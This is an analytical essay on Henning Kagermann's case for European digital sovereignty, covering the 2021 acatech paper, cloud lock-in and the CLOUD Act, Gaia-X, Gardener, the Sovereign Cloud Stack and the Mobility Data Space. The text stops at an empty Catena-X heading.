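# Henning Kagermann on AI as Industrial Policy and European Digital Sovereignty

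## What Kagermann means by digital sovereignty

Henning Kagermann is a German physicist and a former chief executive of the software company SAP. Since leaving SAP in 2009, he has worked mainly on technology policy through acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises the government and the public. He argues that Germany and Europe need their own capabilities in AI, data infrastructure and industrial platforms so that they are not at the mercy of American and Chinese suppliers. This aim is commonly called digital sovereignty. The fullest account of his position is Kagermann, Streibich and Suder's *Digitale Souveränität*, a paper of about thirty pages that acatech published in 2021.

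According to a CV from KUKA, a robot maker on whose supervisory board he has sat, Kagermann took a degree in experimental physics in Munich and a doctorate in theoretical physics in Braunschweig, where he worked at the university until he moved to software development at SAP in 1982. He joined SAP's executive board in 1991, ran the company with Hasso Plattner, one of its founders, from 1998, and became sole chief executive in 2003. He was one of acatech's two presidents from 2009 until May 2018, when Karl-Heinz Streibich succeeded him, as acatech reported in *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues* (2018). Kagermann then became chairman of the academy's Board of Trustees, the post listed on his acatech profile page, *Henning Kagermann*.

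Kagermann is best known for Industrie 4.0, the German programme for digitally linking machines, products and people in manufacturing, though he shares the credit. The computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster described its origins in *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), an interview with DFKI, the German AI research centre he founded. He and Kagermann belonged to a group that advised the government on future projects, and in September 2010 the group chose one built around networked production. At an acatech meeting that December, Wahlster suggested the name because "cyber-physical production systems" was too unwieldy. Wahlster, Kagermann and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the research ministry published the idea on 1 April 2011, and Chancellor Angela Merkel used the term at the Hanover trade fair two days later.

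Kagermann's part in Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national forum on AI, was less direct. The platform's *Concentrating knowledge, illustrating perspectives* reports that the research ministry launched it in 2017 at acatech's suggestion. Kagermann was co-president of acatech at the time, but the other president, Dieter Spath, chaired the forum with the research minister, according to the platform's *Working life of the future*.

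He later sat on the Zukunftsrat, or Future Council, in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz discussed innovation and technological sovereignty with people from industry, science and the unions. acatech's *Future Council of the Federal Chancellor* page names Kagermann as chair of the steering committee in one passage and acatech's president, Thomas Weber, in another. The government's list of August 2024 (Bundesregierung, *Zukunftsrat des Bundeskanzlers*, 2024) names Weber as chair and Kagermann as a member.

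### How the 2021 paper came about

Both of Kagermann's co-authors are advisers with ties to business or policy. Streibich had run Software AG, another German software company, until 2018, and Katrin Suder worked at an advisory firm in Hamburg. Digital sovereignty was a high political priority when they wrote. Germany had made it a theme of its presidency of the EU Council, and Merkel and the heads of government of Denmark, Estonia and Finland had just sent the European Commission an open letter about it.

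Kagermann and colleagues name the 32 people they interviewed and present the paper as a report of the positions that came out of those conversations, though they note that individual interviewees may disagree on particular points. Twenty-three of the 32 came from companies, including three each from SAP, Bosch and the state-owned Bundesdruckerei, which develops security and identity technology. The others came from research institutes, business associations and public bodies. Nobody came from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or from a trade union or consumer group. The interviewees know from experience where German industry depends on others, but they also have products to sell, and some of the proposals would build directly on the software of SAP, Siemens, Bosch and Software AG. It seems fairest to read the paper as a well-informed statement of what large German industrial and software companies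 wanted in early 2021.

### The argument and the definition

The argument starts from a difference between consumer and industrial markets. Kagermann and colleagues write that the United States and China have built a clear lead in consumer platforms, and do not expect European companies to close it in the foreseeable future. They consider the industrial market still open because many sectors have only begun to digitise and no platform dominates.

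They worry about how dominance spreads. A hyperscaler, meaning a global cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google, first sells computing power and storage. Customers then build on its development tools, their data accumulate there, and leaving becomes too expensive, which the industry calls lock-in. The data also give the hyperscaler a head start in AI. The three conclude that if American or Chinese hyperscalers built or controlled the places where industrial companies exchange data, Germany and Europe would suffer serious economic harm and lose room to act. They argue that industrial platforms therefore have to emerge in Europe now, before somebody else's become the standard.

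The argument assumes that industry will develop as the consumer internet did, which is doubtful. In the DFKI interview, Wahlster, one of the 32 interviewees, argued that a platform for connected machines is of little use in a factory without the coded knowledge of engineers and skilled workers, and that German suppliers still had a lead of one or two years. Wahlster is hardly a neutral judge of Industrie 4.0, but his point about factory knowledge is plausible, and it suggests that hyperscalers cannot easily enter this market. However, a machine builder can keep all its know-how and still be locked in because it cannot afford to leave the cloud its software runs on. The argument is therefore stronger for the underlying infrastructure than for industrial applications.

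Kagermann and colleagues define digital sovereignty as the ability of individuals, companies and policymakers to decide freely how, and with what priorities, to shape digital change. They attach three conditions, which they call levers:

1. Suitable technology and data must be available, either because Europeans master them or because they have secured access to them, "also in times of crisis".
2. Companies and public bodies must have the skills, and enough trained people, to judge, check and use digital technology.
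3. The EU's single market must let companies grow. Regulation and industrial policy should help to offset disadvantages such as the larger supply of venture capital in the United States and the limits on access to the Chinese market.

Nearly all of the paper then deals with the first lever. The three say so and add that technology alone will not bring success.

The definition rests on the idea that a sovereign customer is one who can choose between several suppliers. Their best illustration is the office computer. Germany has no significant computer makers, but they think this hardly matters, because a company can buy its machines from anyone and run the same software on them. With the cloud, the customer loses that freedom because infrastructure and software are tied together.

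Shutting out foreign suppliers would therefore be self-defeating, since it would leave Europe with less to choose from. The three want foreign technology companies to operate in Europe on European terms for cybersecurity, data protection and personal rights. They reject both a Chinese-style "Great Firewall" and a market in which the strongest company sets the rules. Where no choice exists, they recommend that Europe invest in the next generation of a technology instead of rebuilding the current one. They also recommend avoiding lock-in through open standards, interoperability (different systems can work together) and portability (customers can move their data and software elsewhere). Finally, they want Europe to secure its strategically important companies and technologies by helping them grow worldwide.

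The programme still gives the state a large role. The three want protection against foreign takeovers in the chip industry, strategic public procurement, and strict conditions on the American chip company Nvidia's planned purchase of the chip designer ARM. In telecoms they want industrial policy to strengthen European suppliers such as Nokia and Ericsson against American and Asian competitors. Most of these measures aim to keep suppliers in the market or add new ones, which fits the argument from choice, but the telecoms proposal comes close to the protectionism they reject.

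### The eight levels

Kagermann and colleagues divide digital technology into eight levels to show where Europe has a choice and where it does not. Each level builds on those below it.

| Level | What it covers | Their assessment in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 7. European law and values | Cybersecurity, encryption, digital identities, certification, standards | Strong expertise, poor coordination between countries |
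| 6. Software | Operating systems, office and business software, AI, open source | Heavy dependence on Windows, iOS, Android and Microsoft Office; much of the rest uncritical |
| 5. European data spaces | Data exchange under shared rules, for example in transport or health | American and Chinese lead in consumer data; industrial data spaces mostly still to come |
| 4. Platform-as-a-service | Ready-made environments for building and running applications | Consumer market lost for now; industrial market open but fragmented |
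| 3. Infrastructure-as-a-service | Rented computing power, storage and networks | No quick replacement for the American hyperscalers |
| 2. Communications infrastructure | Broadband, mobile networks, satellite navigation | Very few suppliers of mobile access networks |
| 1. Components | Microchips, sensors, actuators, manufacturing technology | Strong in sensors and actuators; dependent on Asia for the most advanced chips |
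| 0. Raw materials and precursors | Rare earths, high-purity chemicals | Autonomy unattainable |

AI is deliberately spread across the levels instead of having its own. It appears at four of them, as specialised chips, computing centres, development platforms and software, and also draws on the data at level 5. The three argue that creating new value in industry requires command of the whole production chain for AI, from chips and data through algorithms to the sensors and actuators that connect software to a machine. A country that has excellent AI researchers but lacks the rest of the chain would not meet this requirement.

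Level 7 is a slightly odd fit, because law and values are not a technology that software runs on. The chapter is mostly about cybersecurity, and the three authors say that attacks affect every level.

Raw materials, the bottom level of the table, pose a bigger problem for the idea. If each level depends on the one below, and Europe will always import raw materials, then Europe cannot be fully self-sufficient at any level. Kagermann and colleagues accept this. They propose monitoring, second sources, recycling and research into substitutes, which make dependence less dangerous without ending it. Sovereignty as they describe it therefore depends partly on access to things that others own.

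### Does access to a foreign supplier count?

By the wording of the first lever, a technology is available if Europeans either master it or have secured access to it. But the three authors do not apply this consistently. On encryption, they say flatly that sovereignty can come only from comprehensive skills of one's own, not from access to an outside supplier.

They do not explain why encryption is different. It is probably because a buyer who cannot examine an encryption method cannot know whether it contains a hidden weakness, so having the product is worth little. Rare earths, by contrast, do the same job whoever mined them. Their remarks on advanced chips suggest the same reasoning. Europe cannot make these chips, but it can keep "a certain sovereignty" by inspecting them and encrypting the data they process. So they seem to assume a condition that the definition leaves out, which is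 that access is enough when the customer can check what it has bought, and preferably replace it.

Access is harder to guarantee in a crisis, because a supplier that has signed a contract cannot promise that its government will let it deliver. Kagermann and colleagues note that chips were already moving to the centre of the conflict between the United States and China. They argue that Europe should be strong in some things that other countries need, so that in an escalation it can bargain for the things it lacks. Their example is ASML, a Dutch company with about two thirds of the world market for the lithography machines that chipmakers need. They think mutual dependence may also be possible for advanced raw materials, and they want broad alliances with other countries so that no single economic area has too strong a hold.

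This is closer to deterrence than to a guarantee. It works only if the other side believes that Europe would really withhold the machines, and the paper does not discuss who would decide this or bear the consequences. The underlying situation has not changed much since. A July 2026 paper on the website of the Bundesbank (2026), Germany's central bank, concludes that probably no state can build a fully independent chip supply chain, even in the long term. Its proposals begin with mapping existing dependencies, including those that favour Europe. If full independence is indeed unattainable, nobody can guarantee access that is "secured, also in times of crisis", and it would be more accurate to talk about how likely access is to survive a crisis, and for how long.

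Kagermann returned to the subject in 2022, in an article with Wahlster about the next decade of Industrie 4.0. They describe sovereignty in more practical terms, as the freedom to choose one's technology, business partner and location. Location mainly means where a company stores and processes its data, subject to local law. They also put more weight on supply chains after the shortages of the preceding years. They want companies to have several sources and be able to rearrange production when one fails.

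The emphasis on location helps a company decide where to put its data, but Kagermann and colleagues had already raised a problem with it a year earlier. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are in Europe. A manufacturer that picks a data centre in Frankfurt has chosen German law, but American law still applies if the operator is American, so the location protects the manufacturer only if it also chooses the right partner.

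### The Franco-German definition of 2026

The German and French governments have since put more weight on who owns the supplier. On 17 June 2026 they published a joint definition, which Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) presented in *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). They define digital sovereignty as the ability to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies", including hardware, safely and on one's own terms. The aim is for the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation to be able to act independently and have the final say over its own processes.

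Kagermann and his co-authors began with the freedom to decide, whereas the German and French governments begin with the ability to make and control things, which is a more demanding standard. The governments' central sentence does not mention individuals, who came first in the 2021 definition, although citizens' digital skills come up later.

The governments divide sovereignty into six dimensions: the power to enforce one's own conditions, the ability to design and use technology, value creation in Europe, data protection, the ability to replace one system with another, and resilient infrastructure. Much of this matches the 2021 paper, including open standards, interoperability and an explicit rejection of protectionism. The clearest departure is in the first dimension, where the measures include using products from a provider whose top holding company is headquartered in the EU or, under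 certain risk-dependent conditions, in a "trusted international partner state". Trusted partners are those that respect human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law and meet basic data protection standards.

The BMDS text is not legally binding, leaves out defence and national security, and places no conditions on what private companies buy. It lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another, and its requirements rise with the risk. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, wants to write the definition into coming EU legislation, which would give it more force than any acatech paper has.

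A German manufacturer that can move its software freely between three American clouds would do well on the 2021 paper's main test, a choice between several suppliers, though the CLOUD Act would be a serious reservation. Under the 2026 definition, it would do well on being able to replace one system with another, but its result on the first dimension would depend on whether the United States is a trusted partner. The two governments gave criteria for trust but did not list the countries that meet them.

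## Cloud computing, Gaia-X and a shared platform for industry

Few companies can move their software freely between clouds. They could once choose hardware and software separately, but in the cloud, as Kagermann and colleagues describe it, they lose that freedom in three steps:

1. A global network of data centres costs so much that only a few hyperscalers can afford one, and their size then gives them a further advantage.
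2. Storage and computing power differ little between suppliers. To avoid competing on price alone, the hyperscaler ties them to its own application platform, which includes databases, development tools and AI services.
3. Customers' software and data collect on that platform, which makes leaving expensive and gives the hyperscaler its head start in AI.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), written for a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, supports most of this account. Customers who want to leave face long contracts, proprietary data formats and fees for taking their data out. Their staff have often trained on one supplier's tools, and more than a million people hold certificates from Amazon Web Services (AWS) alone. AWS, Microsoft and Google hold around 70 per cent of the European market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in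 2022 and has been stable since.

The link from data to AI is the weakest part of the argument. Storing a manufacturer's data does not give a cloud company the right to train AI on it. The European Commission describes another route from cloud to AI, in which hyperscalers bundle new AI applications with their existing cloud products and use their privileged access to computing power. A manufacturer can forbid the use of its data by contract, but that would not stop hyperscalers from bundling.

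### The US CLOUD Act

Kagermann and his co-authors see a separate risk in the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. According to the European Commission, American authorities can use the law in criminal proceedings. They need a warrant that meets the standard of probable cause to obtain the contents of communications, so the law does not let them search factory data at will. But no European court or authority has to take part. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities.

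The law can also apply to foreign companies with a sufficient presence in the United States, so a European cloud provider with a large American business might receive such a demand. Switching to a European supplier therefore reduces the risk but does not always eliminate it.

The three authors recommend working with the hyperscalers in Europe under European law while building European alternatives. Working with the hyperscalers does not solve the problem they describe, since these companies remain subject to the Act. The authors concede that Europe had not yet found an answer to it.

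For many manufacturers, losing their cloud service altogether would be worse than a search warrant for their data. The European Commission gives the example of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Choosing a data centre in Europe does not remove this risk, which is separate from the CLOUD Act.

### Moving a factory application between clouds

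Kagermann and colleagues wanted to turn cloud infrastructure back into a commodity, as interchangeable as an office computer. They did not expect anyone to replace the hyperscalers soon, even if Gaia-X, the European initiative for common cloud and data rules, succeeded.

Their main tool is the container, a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run. Kubernetes, open-source software that originated at Google, starts containers on a group of machines called a cluster, restarts them when they fail and adds more when demand rises. Most clouds can run Kubernetes, but each has its own way of setting up the underlying machines and networks.

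SAP's open-source project Gardener takes over that task. According to Gardener (2025), the project's own account, it can create and maintain clusters on AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and OpenStack, an open-source system for running data centres. An engineer describes the cluster the company needs, and Gardener sets up the machines and network at the chosen provider. It also handles updates and replaces passwords and certificates. The engineer uses the same commands at every provider.

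The Sovereign Cloud Stack (SCS), which began as a project within Gaia-X, works at a lower technical level. It gives cloud providers free software, precise standards and documented operating procedures for building the cloud itself. If enough providers follow these, customers find the same interfaces at each one and can treat the providers' clouds as one large virtual cloud.

Suppose a maker of car parts uses a hyperscaler's cloud services to inspect welds. Cameras photograph each weld, an AI service checks the images for cracks, and a database records the results. The company now wants to move to a European provider.

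| Part of the application | What the move requires |
|---|---|
| Inspection program, packed in containers | Little: engineers start the same containers on a new cluster |
| Stored photographs | Copying, and possibly a fee for taking them out |
| Results in a common open-source database | Exporting and importing the data, with a short interruption |
| Results in a database that only the hyperscaler offers | Converting the data and rewriting the code that reads and writes them |
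| The hyperscaler's own image-recognition service | Finding or training another model, then testing it again on the factory's welds |

The program itself is the easy part, but the last two rows could cost more than everything else together, and European providers are weakest there. The European Commission compared a sample of European and American services and found that European providers mostly cover the core services well. Their gaps are in AI platforms, integrated data analysis and "serverless" computing, where the customer supplies only code and the provider manages the machines.

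Kagermann and his co-authors therefore go too far when they write that a container layer breaks the hyperscalers' lock-in strategy. The layer frees the application from the infrastructure but not from the proprietary services the application calls. The car-parts maker could have avoided most of the trouble by choosing an open-source database and packing its own AI model into a container, but it would have had to do more work itself. Gardener has since made this option somewhat easier. Apeiro, the SAP-led project that includes Gardener, reports that Gardener was among the first to meet a common standard for running AI on Kubernetes.

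In their 2022 article, Kagermann and Wahlster called for "sky computing", a cloud of clouds that would do more than let applications move from one cloud to another. One layer of software would translate between the clouds' incompatible interfaces, and another would connect the clouds so that an application could run on several at once. They thought factories would need this to reuse materials in a circular economy, which would involve thousands of companies supplying and using data.

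Sky computing could in principle solve the database problem in the fourth row of the table. But someone would have to write and maintain a translation for every proprietary service, and translation doesn't help when the new provider lacks the AI service being used.

### A shared platform for connected factories

Kagermann and colleagues apply similar thinking to factory software, taking up a plan from industrial working groups for a platform that no single vendor would own. Its two main uses would be to let machine builders sell the use of a machine as a service instead of selling the machine, and to let a factory link all its machines, whoever had made them.

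Machines would connect through open standards such as OPC UA, which lets equipment from different makers exchange data. Computers in or near the factory would analyse the data in real time, partly with AI, and another layer of software would control production. A consortium would plan and test this common base. Siemens, SAP, Bosch and Software AG would keep selling their own products on top of it, while the interfaces between the products would be developed jointly as open source.

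They give fragmentation as the reason. European companies lead the world in some kinds of business software but have only about a tenth of the market value of their American counterparts, which the three partly blame on a European market too divided for companies to grow in. With common interfaces, a machine builder could connect its equipment once instead of once per platform, and a start-up could sell to the customers of all four companies.

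Telecoms offer an encouraging precedent. The European Commission notes that after Europe introduced the GSM mobile standard, networks of smaller suppliers combined their specialised products across the single market. In the cloud, European providers instead formed partnerships with hyperscalers or specialised in a region or a single type of service.

Common interfaces would connect the products but would not remove differences between national rules. The three authors want a completed digital single market to address those. The four companies also had mixed incentives. An interface that lets customers add a competitor's product also makes it easier for them to leave, so the company with the most customers has the least to gain.

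In their 2022 article, Kagermann and Wahlster do not mention the plan for a joint product platform or a consortium to build one. They put their hopes in shared standards, especially the Asset Administration Shell, a common digital description of a machine or part that different companies' software can read. This keeps the plan's open interfaces but drops the more difficult part, which required four competitors to coordinate their development.

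### Gaia-X and its critics

Gaia-X was supposed to provide common rules for the infrastructure underneath. According to the 2021 paper, it would set binding standards for both European and foreign providers, so that customers could combine services and move between them. France and Germany launched it in 2019, and an association to run it followed in 2020. Gaia-X produces rules, standards and certificates. It has built no data centres and sells no cloud services, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

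Some of the harshest criticism of Gaia-X has come from the European companies it was meant to help. The French cloud provider Scaleway left in November 2021. According to ITPro's *Gaia-X*, the company praised the original aims but complained that a "polarisation paradox" was slowing the work and reinforcing an unbalanced market. The AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, which features Gaia-X's former chief executive Francesco Bonfiglio, describes bitter battles among the association's members, who include Microsoft and Amazon. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, as quoted by Fraunhofer ISST, called the results of Gaia-X and similar alliances "minimal so far".

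Others want to give up on Gaia-X. EuroStack, which campaigns for European technology, complains of "bureaucratic inertia" and points to Agdatahub, a founding member that went into liquidation despite €4.8 million in funding, though one failed company proves little about an association's work. The Dutch technologist Bert Hubert makes a broader case in *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*, on berthub.eu, arguing that Gaia-X will never lead to a European cloud, even indirectly, and that its existence holds back better attempts.

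Gaia-X replied to Hubert that it had never planned to build an EU cloud. This is a fair answer with respect to the 2021 paper, in which Kagermann and his two co-authors expected Gaia-X to provide standards, not a substitute for AWS. The fall in European market share is also poor evidence against Gaia-X, because much of the fall came before the association had done anything. But Kagermann and his co-authors did expect Gaia-X to reduce lock-in and dependence on the hyperscalers, and it is hard to see much effect when three American companies still hold around 70 per cent of the market.

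It is harder to say whether Gaia-X should have admitted the hyperscalers at all. The journal article *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026) finds it paradoxical that an initiative meant to challenge the dominant providers includes them. The 2021 paper did call for including foreign companies on European terms, and standards for moving between clouds would be of little use if the largest clouds ignored them. But a company can follow European rules without belonging to the association that writes them, and one that profits from lock-in has an obvious interest in weak rules on switching. Kagermann and his co-authors do not discuss how to keep the two roles separate.

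Ulrich Ahle, then chief executive of Gaia-X, later said at a summit in Porto that American or Chinese clouds were fine for a large part of the market, but that only providers with headquarters in Europe could offer the highest level of sovereignty. Channel Dive reports that he gave the CLOUD Act as the reason. The same argument continues in Brussels, where the EU's plans for sovereign clouds still leave room for American companies, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*.

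Money has become a more immediate problem. In October, Ahle told El Español (*Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)*, 2026) that data spaces, in which companies exchange data under shared rules, must survive once public funding ends. El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reported in November that Gaia-X, under a new chief executive and with EU recovery funds running out, had made connecting data spaces a lower priority. Such interoperability was a main reason Kagermann and his co-authors supported Gaia-X. In 2027 the association will focus on getting its existing technology into use and applying it to AI agents. Its Vienna summit in November still drew 400 participants, according to Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026).

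### Gardener and the Sovereign Cloud Stack since 2021

Gardener has done better, with users including SAP, Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems and STACKIT, the cloud business of the German retailer Schwarz Group. It now belongs to NeoNephos, a foundation within Linux Foundation Europe that SAP presents as neutral governance for the project. Linux Foundation Europe's *NeoNephos Foundation Announces Intent to Launch* says the foundation is starting with software from an SAP project under an Important Project of Common European Interest, an EU category that lets member states subsidise large cross-border projects.

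STACKIT also won public business. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded a €180 million contract for sovereign cloud services to four providers, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). VSHN's *EUR 180 Million for Sovereign Cloud* names them as STACKIT, Scaleway, Proximus and Post Telecom Luxembourg, and adds that one consortium scored lower because a hyperscaler was involved. The contract is small compared with the European cloud market, which was worth about €70 billion in 2022. Still, Scaleway made more progress here by selling to the EU than it had as a member of Gaia-X.

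The Sovereign Cloud Stack has continued since its public funding ended on 31 December 2024, but it remains small. The Open Source Business Alliance, a German industry association, and 14 of its members took over the standards the next day, according to Sovereign Cloud Stack (2024). ScaleUp's *SCS Summit 2025* reports that three providers had certified infrastructure clouds by the time of the project's 2025 summit. On 1 September 2026, Sovereign Cloud Stack's *SCS Compliance Monitor* listed four, all run by German companies. It also listed three certified Kubernetes services. The two that use Gardener passed the current tests, and the third did not. OVHcloud, Deutsche Telekom and STACKIT were not on the list, so customers cannot yet choose between large certified clouds.

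### SAP's interest in the recommendations

The 2021 paper calls the Gardener Cloud Foundation a promising project and recommends European support for it. Kagermann used to run SAP, which set up the foundation with Deutsche Telekom, and the paper's diagram of Gardener draws on an unpublished SAP manuscript. The paper names two alternatives, Rancher and Kubermatic, but does not compare them with Gardener, so its praise has little value as an independent assessment.

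This doesn't mean that the advice was bad or that Kagermann gave it for SAP's sake. Gardener is open source, so anyone can use it without buying from SAP, and STACKIT and several smaller providers have since chosen it for their own business. But SAP keeps a strong position. The Linux Foundation's *NeoNephos Foundation Welcomes BWI GmbH, SUSE LLC, and Fraunhofer ISST as Members* gives an SAP address for the chair of the governing board.

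SAP was not the only interested party. Peter Ganten, one of the 32 interviewees, chairs the Open Source Business Alliance. The paper also recommends supporting the alliance, which now owns the Sovereign Cloud Stack trademarks.

SAP's interest may show more clearly in which kinds of lock-in the paper tries to reduce. Interchangeable infrastructure would help SAP, which needs clouds to run its software on. Kagermann and his colleagues acknowledge that leaving European business software, SAP's main product, is very costly for customers, much as it is with Microsoft Office. Yet they see little cause for concern about access to such software and propose no equivalent of Gardener for it. By their own test of sovereignty, the freedom to choose between suppliers, a manufacturer that cannot afford to leave SAP has a problem too, even though SAP is German.

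## Sharing data between companies through the Mobility Data Space

A company that can change clouds freely still has only its own data. Kagermann and his two colleagues think this is too little for AI, which they believe depends entirely on having large amounts of data to find patterns in. European companies already lack the consumer data they need for new products, and the three feared that they would also lack industrial data if the hyperscalers built the data spaces for industry first.

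The claim about AI is too sweeping. A factory that makes millions of identical parts may have enough images to train an inspection system, and models trained on general data can often learn a new task from few examples. Sharing matters most where each company has only a fragment of the relevant data. A carmaker knows where its own cars skidded but not where other companies' cars did, and a bus company doesn't know how many people are about to get off a delayed train. Transport is therefore a favourable test of the argument, and the three authors use it as their main example.

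They think Germany makes far too little use of its data, and blame missing standards, legal uncertainty and unwillingness to share, among other things. The Mobility Data Space (MDS), which acatech was developing for the German transport ministry when they wrote, was meant to overcome these obstacles.

### How the exchange works

MDS follows a design called International Data Spaces, which the German research organisation Fraunhofer began in 2015. It has no central store of data. Each participant uses a connector, software that sends and receives data under agreed terms, either installed on its own systems or through a browser. An undated presentation by Mobility Data Space describes the route to a transfer:

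1. The supplier publishes a description of its data in a shared catalogue, but not the data themselves.
2. An interested company finds the description and negotiates terms with the supplier.
3. The two connectors exchange the data directly, and no third party can read them on the way.

Taking part is voluntary, and suppliers choose their customers. Földi (2025) explains in *Öffentliche Dateninfrastrukturen im Mobilitätssektor* that everyone accepts the membership terms, and suppliers can attach further conditions to a particular offer, such as a price or a permitted purpose. An identity service confirms who the participants are.

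Suppose a start-up builds an app for commuters who drive to a station, take a train and then catch a bus. The companies and terms in this table are invented, but the MDS catalogue covers parking, public transport and vehicle data.

| Supplier | Data | What the start-up may do |
|---|---|---|
| Car park operator | Free spaces, updated every minute | Show them to users for a fee, but not resell them |
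| Railway | Timetable and current delays | Use them freely, because they are open data |
| Bus company | How full each bus is likely to be | Recommend a bus, but not publish the figures or pass them on |
| Carmaker | Slow traffic and icy roads reported by its cars | Calculate driving times, then delete the data after a day |

One morning the train is running twelve minutes late. The app works out that the commuter will miss the usual bus and that the next one will be full, so it suggests parking at a different station on another line. No supplier could have worked this out alone, and none of them has to show its data to the others. The railway's data would probably come from the Mobilithek, the federal platform for open mobility data, whose offers companies can also find through MDS. The start-up needs a legal basis under EU data protection law to use the commuter's location, and joining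 a data space does not provide one.

### What the connectors can enforce

acatech describes the data as staying with their owner. This is true in the sense that MDS keeps no copy, but a customer who receives the data does have one. Up to that point, the connectors can enforce a good deal. They can turn away a company whose identity does not check out, encrypt the transfer, record it, and stop deliveries when the contract ends. Once the bus company's figures are in the start-up's database, mainly the contract and the threat of legal action prevent the start-up from selling them.

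The original Fraunhofer design was stricter. It would keep the data inside the recipient's connector, let only approved programs process them, and release only the results. The start-up could then receive a recommendation for the 8.10 bus without seeing the passenger figures. But someone has to write and approve a program for each use, and the supplier has to trust a machine that its customer operates.

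AI makes misuse harder to detect. A bus company that suspects a rival of training a model on its figures would struggle to prove it, and could not simply ask for the data back. Kagermann and his co-authors go too far when they write that the design secures each supplier's control because conditions of use can travel with the data. The recipient's systems may do nothing to enforce those conditions.

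### Why companies hold back

The three authors name two conditions for success. The first is that all the important companies and public bodies commit to supplying data. The authors admit that others had tried for some years to get this commitment and failed.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two competing transport companies, A and B, would each gain €5 million from the other's data, but each would lose €3 million of its competitive advantage by handing over its own.

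| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Neither gains anything |

Both companies do better if both share than if neither does. But whatever the other does, each is €3 million better off withholding, so neither shares.

Better connectors do not solve this on their own. If strict terms of use cut the loss from sharing from €3 million to €1 million, sharing would become more attractive for both companies, but each would still be €1 million better off keeping its data to itself. A payment can solve the problem. If B pays A €4 million, both end up €1 million ahead, A after its loss and B after the payment. An agreement under which each company shares only if the other does would also work. The marketplace side of MDS, which lets suppliers charge and choose their customers, may therefore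 matter more than its security technology.

Real companies do not know these numbers in advance. Company A cannot tell what a rival will learn from its data, and the data may be worth little until many others join, because a map of icy roads based on one brand of car has large gaps. If A would lose €6 million and B would gain only €5 million, no price would suit both, and A would refuse to share even if passengers or other companies would gain much more.

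The second condition is that regulation and industrial policy prevent the data space from simply helping the hyperscalers extend their dominance faster. The three authors do not describe the rules they have in mind. Their worry is reasonable, because a company that already has maps, millions of phone users and vast computing power can do more with the same traffic data than a start-up can. Yet the project's initial group included large platform companies. The government also promised access to anyone who followed the non-discriminatory rules, according to Bundesregierung's *Umgang und Pläne des Bundes für einen Datenraum Mobilität* (2021), an answer to questions from members of parliament. Each supplier must therefore decide whether to sell to a hyperscaler, and one with a good offer has little reason to refuse it for the sake of European start-ups.

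### MDS since 2021

According to ALICE (2026), a European logistics network, MDS goes back to a 2019 resolution of the Concerted Action Mobility, a series of high-level government talks on transport. In May 2021 acatech founded a non-profit company, DRM Datenraum Mobilität GmbH, to run it. acatech's *Vernetzter Verkehr* (2021) states that any revenue must go towards costs and improvements. Several federal states and other companies became shareholders that October, and regular operation was due to begin in January 2022.

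Kagermann's documented role is as an advocate. In April 2018, shortly before he handed over the acatech presidency, he told a Berlin conference that digitalisation was making it possible to connect different forms of transport much more closely, according to acatech's *An integrated approach to mobility* (2018). That September he became chair of a government advisory body, according to acatech's *National Platform Future of Mobility launched at first Steering Committee meeting* (2018). Three years later he co-wrote the paper that recommended MDS. But when acatech announced the operating company, Streibich, by then its president, spoke for the academy, and the announcement does not mention Kagermann.

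The paper was not a neutral assessment of MDS, since Streibich was recommending a project of the academy he led, and one of the interviewees, Oliver Zipse, ran BMW, which later became a shareholder in MDS.

By February 2026 the acatech Foundation held the majority of the company, according to ERTICO (2026), a European organisation for intelligent transport. The other shareholders included BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, Deutsche Bahn, DHL and the states of Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia. Bringing three rival carmakers into one company is an achievement, although owning a share does not oblige them to offer their most valuable data.

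Membership has grown much more slowly than planned. In 2021 the operating company expected 150 users in 2022 and 1,050 in 2026. According to the undated MDS presentation, the community has more than 160 organisations. Members may not be the same as users, and the number may have risen since, but it would have to grow more than sixfold to reach the 2026 target.

The supply of data looks healthier. BMW provides data from about eight million connected cars in Europe through MDS. In February 2026, MDS also signed an agreement with Data for Road Safety, a group of carmakers, technology companies and road authorities that exchange warnings about hazards such as wrong-way drivers. At about the same time, Bosch was adding its first road-hazard products to the portal, according to Transport Journal (2026). However, the number of connected cars does not measure how many companies use the data or what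 they earn from it.

Several of the best-documented uses involve public data or road safety. The tyre maker Bridgestone uses vehicle data to find potholes for local authorities, and the software company Solita uses data from Baden-Württemberg's open platform to show towns where parking spaces are free. These services are useful, but suppliers give up little by contributing data to them, so they are not strong evidence that MDS can persuade competitors to exchange data when they would lose an advantage by sharing it.

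Since 2025, companies have paid a membership fee based on their turnover, but the transport ministry was still funding MDS in June 2026. *Daten, die bewegen*, a 2025 position paper by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, concludes that MDS has met the original expectations of a central data hub only to a limited extent. Bitkom wants federal money to go to a single platform, the Mobilithek, while MDS funds itself and competes with other providers. That would be a fair test of whether companies value MDS, but a hard one, because the data space becomes more useful as more companies join, and high fees would keep out the small companies it was also meant to help.

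### Catena-X

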